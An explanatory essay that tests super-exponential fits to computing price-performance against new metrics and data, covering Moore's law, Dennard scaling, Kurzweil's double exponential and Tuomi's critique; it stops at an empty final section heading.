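# Super-exponential trends in computing hardware: do the fits survive a new metric, newer data and the end of Moore's-law scaling?

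## What a super-exponential trend is and how one is fitted

Progress in the speed and cost of computers is usually described as exponential, meaning that performance rises by a constant percentage each year and so doubles at regular intervals. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Several authors who assembled longer histories, some reaching back to the nineteenth century, have concluded that progress was super-exponential. In their fits, the annual percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

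On a logarithmic plot, where equal steps up the vertical axis represent equal multiplications, a straight line means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. A super-exponential trend bends upward on the same plot. Even if the bend is slight over the years with data, it can greatly change a forecast.

### Four curves and their doubling times

If $y(t)$ is performance in year $t$, the slope of its natural logarithm, $\ln y$, is the growth rate in that year, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ divided by that slope. When $\ln y$ curves over time, the doubling time changes from year to year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted four forms to the same data. The table gives each form and its doubling time, where every symbol except $t$ is a fitted parameter.

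| Trend | Formula | Doubling time in year $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\ln y = \alpha + \beta t$ | $\ln 2/\beta$, the same in every year |
| Double exponential | $\ln y = \zeta + e^{\eta+\theta t}$ | $\ln 2/(\theta e^{\eta+\theta t})$, which shrinks by a constant percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | $\ln y = \ln C - p\,\ln(t_s - t)$ | $(\ln 2/p)(t_s - t)$, which shrinks by a constant number of days a year and hits zero in year $t_s$ |
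| Piecewise exponential | $\ln y = \alpha + \beta t$ up to year $\tau$, plus $\gamma(t-\tau)$ afterwards | $\ln 2/\beta$ before $\tau$, $\ln 2/(\beta+\gamma)$ after it |

In a double exponential, the logarithm of performance grows exponentially, apart from the constant $\zeta$. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed this form for computing in 2001. The doubling time of a double exponential keeps getting shorter but never reaches zero, so performance stays finite at every date. In a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero in the year $t_s$, when the formula divides by zero and performance becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No machine can be infinitely fast, so a series that has followed a hyperbola must leave it before $t_s$.

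Nagy and colleagues write the hyperbola differently, as $y = (1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t))^{1/\lambda}$. This formula becomes the plain exponential when $\lambda$ is zero and the hyperbola in the table, with $p = -1/\lambda$, when $\lambda$ is negative. Testing whether a trend is exponential therefore means checking whether the data put $\lambda$ clearly below zero. The doubling time changes by $\lambda \ln 2$ years per calendar year, so $\lambda = -0.1$ would mean that it shortens by about 25 days every year.

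An analyst usually fits these curves by taking the logarithm of each data point and choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of squared distances between the curve and the points. Because of the logarithms, an error by a factor of two counts the same for a machine from 1900 as for one from 2000. Nagy and colleagues use a record series, which keeps only the machines that beat every earlier one, so they do not need to track every computer ever sold. They also allow errors to be correlated, with a correlation that weakens as the gap in years grows. Machines built around the same time as one above the trend tend to be above it too, so treating the points as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence.

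### A worked example

Suppose a series starts at 1 operation per second and doubles every four years for eight years, every two years for the next eight, and every year for the last eight. Sampled every four years, it runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 64, 1,024 and 16,384. Curves can be fitted to the logarithms of these values by least squares, and each can be extended twenty years past the last point, to year 44.

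| Fit | Worst miss on the seven points | Value in year 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | factor of 3.6 | $1.2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Broken line with one break | factor of 1.3 | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Double exponential | factor of 1.3 | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Hyperbola | factor of 1.5 | none: infinite in year 29 |

The straight line assumes a constant doubling time of 1.75 years. It is the worst of the four fits, although it accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the logarithms, which might look acceptable on its own. The line runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as a straight line does when the data curve upward.

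The broken line and the double exponential fit the past data equally well, each missing its worst point by a factor of 1.3. Extrapolated twenty years, they differ by more than thirteen orders of magnitude. By then the double exponential has a doubling time of about eight weeks, while the broken line still doubles once a year. Real series have more than seven points, but they also have noise, and curves that fit them similarly well can still extrapolate very differently. Nagy and colleagues found that their curves lay close together over the historical period while the extrapolations "diverge wildly".

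The broken-line fit also shows that a fitted breakpoint need not mark an event. The growth rate of the invented series changed in years 8 and 16, but the best single break falls between years 14 and 15. Nagy and colleagues decline to interpret their own breakpoints as technological revolutions. They also quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that people who pick segments after the fact can tell whatever story they like. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the fitting procedure choose the break instead of choosing it themselves, but they concede that if the trend changed once, the model does not rule out another change next year.

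An out-of-sample test could distinguish the curves. The analyst fits each curve to the early years only and checks it against later ones. A straight line fitted to the invented series up to year 16 looks fine, missing by at most a factor of 1.5, but in year 24 it is too low by a factor of 42.

### What "performance" counts

We still have to choose what $y$ measures. The oldest common measure is instructions per second, which depends on which instructions the machine is running. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, give figures for the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced on a single day in April 1964. The small Model 30 ran 29,000 instructions per second on commercial work and 10,200 on scientific work. The large Model 65 ran 567,000 and 563,000. At their 1964 prices of \$192,000 and \$1,080,000, the large machine ran 3.5 times as many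 commercial instructions per second per dollar as the small one, and nearly 10 times as many scientific ones. Plotting one machine from the family therefore requires choosing a model and a workload, and that choice can change the plotted performance per dollar by a factor of nearly ten.

The measure also needs a denominator. Price-performance divides speed by price, usually adjusted for inflation, while other authors divide by watts, chips, whole machines or hours of rental. Adjusting for inflation matters over long periods. The Model 30's price of \$192,000 is \$1,560,000 in 2018 dollars, which cuts its instructions per dollar by a factor of eight.

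Scientific and graphics computing measure speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and others for the mantissa, which holds its digits. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. The two 8-bit formats in the H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA announced in 2022, keep only two or three bits of mantissa. "One operation" can therefore mean multiplying two sixteen-digit numbers or two numbers with barely one digit each.

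Halving the length of a number format roughly doubles the operations per second. A circuit multiplies two numbers much as a person does long multiplication by hand, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so shorter numbers take far fewer steps. For two 32-bit numbers it multiplies two 24-bit mantissas, which takes $24 \times 24 = 576$ one-bit products. A 16-bit format takes $11 \times 11 = 121$, and an 8-bit format with three stored mantissa bits takes $4 \times 4 = 16$. (The extra bit in each case is a leading 1, which the format leaves out to save space.) In *MFSA* (2026), a design for an AI accelerator, one $24 \times 24$ multiplier splits into two, four or eight narrower ones as the numbers shrink from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. The number of multiplications could in principle grow faster than that, but the numbers also have to reach the multiplier, and wires that carry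 one 32-bit number can carry only two 16-bit ones.

Most of the savings in the adders that sum the products also come from the mantissa. In *MIAO* (2026), cutting the adders' mantissa from seven bits to five shrank the arithmetic array by 12.7 percent, while cutting the exponent from eight bits to five shrank it by only 2.6 percent. Energy falls along with area. *FPnew* (2020) measured an open-source arithmetic unit and found that the energy per number was 60 percent lower in 16 bits than in 32, and a further 58 percent lower in 8.

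Real programs get only part of the gain from shorter number formats. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on its research chip kept the arithmetic units busy 89 percent of the time with 64-bit numbers and 66 percent with 8-bit numbers, because packing and converting the short numbers takes extra steps. If a peak rating rises eightfold between those formats, delivered speed rises about sixfold. A plot of peak ratings will therefore overstate the gain from each switch to a shorter format.

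Manufacturers' ratings can also include a multiplier for sparsity. Many neural networks still work after their users set a large share of the stored numbers to zero, and a chip can skip multiplications by zero. A "sparse" rating counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. The preliminary ratings that NVIDIA (2022) published for the H100 show the effect of each multiplier. The chip did 60 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 120 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers on circuits that do only matrix multiplication. Eight-bit numbers doubled that to 2,000 trillion, and the sparse count doubled it again to 4,000 trillion. NVIDIA's final datasheet lists 67 trillion for 32-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, which is 59 times as high.

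Changing the number format partway through a series can by itself bend the trend. NVIDIA rated the H100 at 3.2 times the speed of its predecessor, the A100, when both used the same 16-bit format, and at 6.4 times when it compared the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's original statement was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging, but eventually defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In any given year, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, noted that it had been roughly doubling every year, and extended the trend to 65,000 in 1975. He drew the trend line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's entry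 *1965*.

Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth into its sources. Components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from circuit layouts that wasted less space, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from that source. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This forecast is a piecewise exponential that bends downward, and it avoids the weakness of a broken line drawn by eye because Moore gave the reason for the break before it happened.

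How long the two-year doubling lasted depends on what you count. Our World in Data finds that it has held for more than half a century. Hennessy and Patterson compare Intel's processors with the 1975 rule and see a slowdown from around 2000, with a shortfall of about fifteenfold, or nearly four doublings, by 2018.

Moore's law concerns numbers of components, and more components do not make a computer faster on their own. The link to speed came from Dennard scaling. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor $\kappa$ and lower its voltage by the same factor, the circuit switches $\kappa$ times faster. It also draws $\kappa^2$ times less power in $\kappa^2$ times less area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With $\kappa = 1.4$,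 about one generation of chips, a manufacturer could fit twice as many transistors on the same area and run them 1.4 times faster with no extra heat, so potential speed per chip rose almost threefold per generation.

The scheme requires the voltage to fall every time transistors shrink, but leakage limits how far it can fall. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. The steepness of that exponential depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour does not scale, but for decades it did not matter. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation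 onward. By 2006, Dennard, Cai and Kumar were projecting future chips at a constant voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*.

The power a circuit draws when it switches is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of the voltage, times the clock frequency. Shrinking a circuit's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 still cuts its capacitance by 1.4. But if the voltage stays constant and the clock frequency still rises by 1.4, each circuit draws as much power as before. Twice as many circuits now fit in the same area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Even if the clock frequency also stays constant, it rises by about 40 percent. Chip makers could not remove that much heat, so they stopped raising clock speeds.

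Horowitz and colleagues show that clock frequencies roughly doubled per generation, faster than transistors sped up, because designers divided the work into ever shorter steps. Power density rose about 30-fold over the same period. So some of the rapid speed growth of the 1990s was a one-time gain, which a curve fitted to those years would include in the trend.

The date given for the end of Dennard scaling depends on what the author looks at. Voltage stopped falling at the start of the 2000s. Hennessy and Patterson say the scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. A common date in between is 2004 to 2006.

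Manufacturers kept getting more transistors on a chip but used them differently. They put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only if a program can do several things at once. A program that spends a tenth of its running time on steps that must run in sequence can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it uses. Every core also gives off heat, so chips slow down or switch off the cores they cannot cool, a practice engineers call dark silicon. Companies also built chips for one kind of work. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015 for running neural networks, does 65,536 8-bit multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson report that it ran 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor on a weighted average of six Google workloads. Much of the growth after the mid-2000s came from chips of this type, and the unit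 used to measure performance changed at about the same time as the hardware.

### Three checks

A fitted curve can bend because the hardware accelerated or because of how someone compiled the data. Three checks help tell these causes apart.

One way to test a super-exponential fit is to change the metric or the normalisation. If operations per second bend upward when each chip is measured in its fastest number format, the same chips should be plotted in 32-bit operations alone, and then per dollar or per watt instead of per chip. Defenders of accelerating growth can fairly reply that 8-bit operations are enough for running neural networks, so switching to them is real progress for buyers who do that. But the gain from lower precision is limited, because going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit.

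The result can also depend on the data window, which runs from the first year in the fit to the last, called the data cutoff. The invented series accelerates over 24 years, but a fit that starts in year 16 gives a perfect exponential with a doubling time of one year. In a long series, the earliest points are few and hard to measure, but because they sit at one end of the trend line, they alone can determine whether it bends.

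The last check is to see what the series did after Dennard scaling failed. Defenders of super-exponential fits argue that accelerating progress never depended on one technology. The trend continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and parallel and specialised chips may have replaced rising clock speeds as the source of progress in the same way. Stalled clock speeds are therefore weak evidence against a fit to price-performance, and the check must use the quantity that was fitted. It is most informative for fits whose data end before about 2004, because every later machine is then an out-of-sample test.

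## Kurzweil's double exponential and the dispute over its data

The idea that computing progress speeds up comes from charts of computing speed per dollar that reach back to about 1900. The best-known are by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, and Kurzweil. Moravec's data stop in 1997, Gray published in 1999, and Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines, so nearly all the hardware built after Dennard scaling failed is an out-of-sample test. The three charts share much of their data, and the innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 and 2003 that such data could not support the conclusion that progress speeds up.

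### Moravec's chart and Gray's three lines

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), a figure he scaled up from an estimate for the retina. To find out when \$1,000 would buy that much computing power, he plotted MIPS per \$1,000 for 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upward.

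Moravec estimated that mechanical and electromechanical calculators raised the speed of calculation a thousandfold over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, or one doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold, or one doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He chose these periods himself, so his account is a piecewise exponential with breaks at round dates. He saw signs of further acceleration in the chart, and expected brain-scale computing in home computers before 2030.

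Moravec's account of the machines in AI laboratories shows how much the measured trend depends on dividing speed by price. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX minicomputer, which cost \$100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. A Sun-3 workstation offered about the same speed for \$10,000 in the mid-1980s, and a low-end personal computer did so for \$1,000 in 1990. Speed per machine stayed about the same, while speed per dollar rose a hundredfold in roughly ten years, doubling every 18 months. A programmer commenting on the blog post *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) similarly recalls that before the mid-1980s computers got cheaper but hardly any faster.

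The chart may exaggerate the bend because its points scatter less in the 1990s than before. Moravec suggests that competition had squeezed out the underperforming machines. If slow or overpriced machines drop out of the data, the average point moves closer to the best one, and the trend steepens even if the best machines improve no faster than before. A record series avoids this because it never included the poor machines. The data collection also changed at about that time. Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the caption to the chart in his book, credits a New York University class with the figures for 1987 to 1994.

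In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, Gray (1999) drew three straight lines rather than Moravec's curve. Performance per dollar doubled every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that, once manufacturers could put very many transistors on a chip. Gray defined performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, and divided it by the price of a system for three years. This partly solves the number-format problem, since a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

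Gray names Moravec as one of his sources, but their figures for the early decades differ widely. Gray's doubling every seven years multiplies performance by about 380 between 1900 and 1960, while Moravec's figures give a factor of about a million. The pre-war estimates are no firmer. *The Progress of Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus, puts the gain at perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the Second World War, followed by a sharp break. The estimates for these early years determine whether the long trend bends smoothly, at a single point or hardly at all.

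### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put forward the double exponential in an essay, and the fitted formula appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. With $S$ for calculations per second per \$1,000, it reads:

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{Year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

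In 1900 the exponent is $6 - 11 = -5$, so \$1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is $20.4 - 11 = 9.4$, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The term that starts at 6 grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, which is 1.2 percent a year, and the growth rate of $S$ rises at the same pace. Taking the slope of the exponent and dividing it into $\log_{10} 2$ gives the doubling time:

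$$T(\text{Year}) = \frac{0.301}{6.00 \times \frac{\ln 3.4}{100} \times 3.4^{(\text{Year}-1900)/100}} \approx \frac{4.1 \text{ years}}{3.4^{(\text{Year}-1900)/100}}$$

The doubling time therefore halves about every 57 years. The table compares the formula with the doubling times in Kurzweil's text and those of Moravec and Gray.

| Around | Kurzweil's formula | Kurzweil's text | Moravec | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
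| 1900 | 4.1 years | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

In his prose, Kurzweil claims shorter doubling times than his own formula gives. The formula reaches a three-year doubling time only in the mid-1920s and a one-year doubling time only in 2015. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* in 2002, he put the doubling time below one year, when the formula gives 14 months.

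Rounding the doubling times to three, two and one years changes the type of curve. A doubling time that falls by a year every half-century gives a hyperbola, here with its singularity around 2050, rather than a double exponential.

Kurzweil takes $10^{16}$ calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain. By his formula, \$1,000 buys this much around 2023, one cent buys it around 2037, and \$1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. He also gives a higher figure of $10^{19}$ for simulating every neuron in detail. This thousandfold increase takes less than nine years on his curve, whereas it would take twenty with a constant two-year doubling time.

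The 2023 date depends very little on the curvature of Kurzweil's formula. If progress had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, \$1,000 would have bought $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2026. Gray's constant one-year doubling stays ahead of Kurzweil's curve until about 2030 if the two start level in 1999. But if the doubling time in 2000 had been three years, the date would be 2066. For a forecast of two or three decades, the rate at the end of the data therefore matters far more than the curvature, and Tuomi disputed that rate.

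The appendix gives no error margins and no comparison with rival curves. Kurzweil says only that the twentieth-century data match the formula. The programmer Ka-Ping Yee re-plotted the figures from Kurzweil's 1999 book in *Progress in computational power* and found that a straight line did not fit them even on a logarithmic scale. But the charts agree partly because they plot the same machines. All of Yee's points except the last, an Athlon processor, came from the book, and Kurzweil's source list for the 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's computer data and one of Moravec's books.

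### The feedback model behind the formula

Kurzweil also explains why the trend should have this shape. His model starts with computing speed per unit cost, $V$, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, $W$. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because engineers use computers to design better ones:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

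Substituting one equation into the other gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, whose solution is $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$. Feedback between computers and knowledge thus produces only an ordinary exponential.

The acceleration comes from a further assumption, that the resources spent on computation, $N$, also grow exponentially:

$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

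$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

The growth rate of knowledge in any year is now $c_1 c_2 c_3 e^{c_4 t}$, which is proportional to that year's resources. If resources stayed level, the growth rate would too. If resources rose by a fixed amount each year, so would the growth rate, and the trend would accelerate more gently than a double exponential. The second exponential in the result comes from Kurzweil's assumption that resources grow exponentially.

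The appendix does not check whether the fitted formula implies plausible growth in resources. For the model to reproduce the formula, $c_4$, the growth rate of resources, has to equal the 1.2 percent a year by which the fitted growth rate rises, so resources can have grown only 3.4-fold in a century. Kurzweil puts the resources available for computation at about \$1 trillion a year. At 1.2 percent growth, \$1 trillion in 2005 implies about \$280 billion in 1900, ten years after the United States first used punch-card tabulators for its census. Real spending must have grown far faster, so the model as written predicts much more acceleration than the formula contains. The model could still fit if progress rose less than proportionally with spending. If spending grew 10 percent a year, for instance, the growth rate of knowledge would have to rise with only about the eighth root of spending.

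Resources in the equations also follow a fixed schedule, regardless of how good computers are. In the Edge interview, Kurzweil describes a loop in which better price-performance attracts more resources. Making $N$ proportional to $V$ adds this loop to the model and changes the equation to $dW/dt = kW^2$, whose solution is a hyperbola.

Kurzweil knew that small changes to his model can produce a singularity. He calls his linear link between computing speed and knowledge conservative, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects, and he stresses in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that innovation multiplies. If each addition to knowledge $W$ multiplies the rate of progress by a constant, $dW/dt = C^W$, knowledge becomes infinite at $t = 1/\ln C$. Any equation of the form $dW/dt = W^a$ with $a$ greater than 1 also makes knowledge infinite in finite time. He rejects these versions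 because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data follow a double exponential.

His alternative derivation uses a network effect. He reckons that a network of $n$ nodes is worth about $\log n$ to each user, hence $n \log n$ in total, and he adds a matching term to the growth of knowledge:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W + W \ln W$$

This gives a double exponential without any growth in resources. (The appendix prints the solution as $e^{e^t}$, which has the right shape but is too large by a constant factor of $e$.) Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, valued a network at $n^2$, which Kurzweil considers too high. With $n^2$ in place of $n \log n$, the same derivation ends in a singularity. The result therefore depends on how much users gain from a larger network, which can't be determined from a list of computers with their speeds and prices.

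### Tuomi's evidence on chips and prices

Tuomi's 2002 article *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* had a broader target than Kurzweil. By then journalists, economists and chip companies routinely cited Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, variously of transistors, processing power or computing per dollar. Moore said he had never predicted 18 months. Tuomi examined the evidence for each version and concluded that none had held.

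He found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the same chip as the processor. One Celeron of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million. This is good evidence that growth was irregular, but weaker evidence against the two-year rule, because the count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months.

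None of this directly addresses Kurzweil's claim, which concerns calculations per dollar. He also treats the integrated circuit as only the latest of five technologies, as in his chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. Tuomi's speed figures are closer to the claim. They show the MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rising about tenfold per decade, or doubling roughly every three years. But an industry newsletter, Microprocessor Report (1995), found that Intel's performance had improved by about 40 percent a year from the 8088 to the 486 and 50 percent a year since then, which gives doubling times of 25 and then 20 months. Tuomi's data mixed fast chips with cheap and low-power ones; Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten varieties. A fit through a whole product range can easily differ from a fit through the best chip of each generation, and Kurzweil's claim concerns the best chips.

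The dispute over prices bears most directly on Kurzweil's formula. Economists track computer prices with hedonic models, which estimate the value of each feature by comparing machines that differ in it, then adjust price changes for improvements in those features. Tuomi collected a dozen such estimates and converted the annual price falls into halving times. He wrote that prices had been falling 20 to 30 percent a year around 1990, which "translates to halving in every 45 or 32 months".

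In his 2003 reply, Kurzweil pointed out that Tuomi had treated a 20 percent fall in price as a 20 percent rise in computing per dollar. When the price drops from \$100 to \$80, the same money buys 25 percent more. The correct halving time is $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 = 3.1$ years, or 37 months, for a 20 percent annual fall and 23 months for a 30 percent fall. Tuomi's later figures contain the same error. The table corrects them and adds the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula for the middle of each period.

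| Quality-adjusted prices | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months | 18 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months | 15 months |

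The correction helps Kurzweil's case for the late 1990s. Tuomi had concluded that price data did not support halving every 18 months even then, but the corrected estimate from the economists Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, which he was using, gives a halving time of 16 months. The price decline also accelerates across their three periods. Tuomi's conclusion still holds for the years around 1990, when halving took 23 to 37 months, well above the popular rule's 18. Before 1989, desktop prices took more than twice as long to halve as Kurzweil's formula requires.

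A larger problem than the slip is that another economist, Ariel Pakes, estimated that computer prices fell 17 percent a year over almost the same period for which Berndt and colleagues found 41. The choice of model changes the halving time from 16 months to 45. Memory chips are a further complication because their price decline slowed in the index that Tuomi cites, from 41 percent a year in the late 1970s to 19 percent in the early 1990s. Kurzweil's defenders can fairly reply that the price of a personal computer is a poor guide to the cost of calculation, because it also covers a screen, a keyboard and a disk drive, which improve at their own speeds. But they then can't use computer prices as independent support for his curve.

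### Which machines, at what price and in which year

In 2003 Tuomi turned to Kurzweil's chart, and Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003) announced that the two would debate at a Stanford conference on accelerating change. Tuomi objected to Kurzweil's choice of machines and to the prices and dates he gave them. He singled out the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe from 1959, and Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, the first machine in Kurzweil's series, which is plotted at 1900.

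Tuomi is right about Babbage's engine. Babbage designed it decades before 1900, and *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also by Nordhaus, notes that nobody built it in his lifetime. One of Kurzweil's listed sources, *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, records that a committee looked into completing the engine in 1879 and judged it impossible. The engine therefore has no market price or measured speed, and dating it to 1900 is arbitrary.

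Kurzweil's formula has performance per dollar rising by 5.1 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 1950 and by 9.3 from 1950 to 2000. For the two halves to be equal, which would make the curve a straight line, the 1900 value would have to be about 19,000 times lower. A bad guess about one imaginary machine could hardly produce a bend that large. An error in the IBM 7090's price or date would matter even less. Around 1959 the formula has performance per dollar doubling every two years, so getting the price wrong by a factor of two, or the date wrong by two years, moves the point by one doubling out of the 48 in the century.

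Dating errors can distort a trend more when they all go in the same direction. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit memory chip, which dates to 1976 by availability and to 1983 by peak shipments. He points out that moving points along the time axis can produce almost any trend line. If an author dated early machines by their design and later ones by volume sales, every doubling time in the series would change. Kurzweil could answer this objection by showing that he dated every machine by the same rule. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a post by Jurvetson with an updated version of the chart, describes each dot as the frontier of price-performance in its day. This is the rule for a record series, and it excludes designs that nobody had built.

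Tuomi also objected that the chart uses peak speeds instead of the speeds at which the machines did useful work. For the first electronic computers, the gap came largely from breakdowns. According to another comment on the 2023 blog post, vacuum-tube machines such as ENIAC calculated for only 50 to 60 percent of the day. Correcting for this would roughly halve the points for the 1940s and early 1950s and make the later rise steeper, which slightly favours Kurzweil. Later machines also fell short of their ratings, for other reasons. The programmer who remembered computers getting cheaper also thought the VAX's rating of 1 MIPS was a gross overestimate, and Tuomi reports that makers in the early 1990s were tuning compilers to the standard speed tests. If the shortfall grew over time, peak ratings would exaggerate the acceleration. But a factor of two in either direction is only one doubling,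 and would not straighten the curve on its own.

Tuomi's most damaging point is that different measures give doubling times anywhere from one year to three. Kurzweil claims that the doubling time fell from three years to one over a century. At a single date, then, the measures disagree by as much as the change he claims over the whole century, so a series that moved from a slow-growing measure to a fast-growing one would show acceleration where there was none. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, took Tuomi's data to be nearer a three-year doubling, and noted how much this matters for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil can reply that his chart keeps to one measure, calculations per second per \$1,000, but the calculation itself changes from one addition on an electromechanical machine to an instruction on a processor that finishes several at once.

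### Why a chain of technologies bends upward

Even if every point on the chart were right, an upward bend would not show that any technology had accelerated. Kurzweil's series passes from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Suppose each technology improves at its own constant rate, so that on a logarithmic plot each one is a straight line:

$$\ln y_i(t) = a_i + b_i t$$

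A record series follows whichever line is highest at the time. Mathematicians call this the upper envelope:

$$E(t) = \max_i\,(a_i + b_i t)$$

If technology 2 starts below technology 1 and later overtakes it, the gap $(a_2 - a_1) + (b_2 - b_1)t$ must go from negative to positive, which requires $b_2 > b_1$. Every takeover therefore raises the growth rate, so the envelope can bend upward or stay straight but never bend downward.

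Gray's lines have this form. If the line that doubles every 2.3 years caught up with the 7-year line in 1957, then in 1940 the newer technology was about 30 times worse value than the older one. A chart of record machines leaves out the newer technology until 1957, so the trend appears to speed up when it takes the lead, even without a feedback loop or growth in spending.

A chain of takeovers and Kurzweil's feedback model can fit the same history but imply different futures. With a fixed number of technologies, progress after the last takeover is exponential at the rate of the fastest one. To stay on Kurzweil's formula, engineers would have to keep finding successors that improve ever faster, with performance per dollar doubling about every seven months by 2057. Moravec argued that such successors usually turn up. He recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips with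 3-micrometre features were close to their limits, but progress sped up because research laboratories already had solutions. He also expected devices that switch by quantum interference to begin taking over within about a decade, but processors still run on conventional transistors.

Better evidence for true acceleration would be a single technology that speeds up while it holds the lead. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a book chapter, provides some. It shows the doubling time falling from two years to one over three decades, most of them in the era of integrated circuits. The price falls for desktop computers also suggest acceleration. But the period included takeovers too, as cheap microprocessors displaced minicomputers and mainframes, and part of the speed-up in the 1990s was the one-time gain from dividing work into shorter steps that Horowitz and colleagues describe.

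Downward bends are more informative than upward ones. When each technology follows a straight line, a takeover can only raise the growth rate, so a slowdown in the record series normally means that some technology's own progress has slowed. The exception is a new technology that arrives already ahead of the old one but improves more slowly, which makes the series jump and then flatten. If growth tapers off without a jump, and the measure and the coverage of the data have stayed the same, the leading technology has slowed and nothing steeper has yet overtaken it.

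## Kurzweil's curve compared with the hardware of 2023 to 2026

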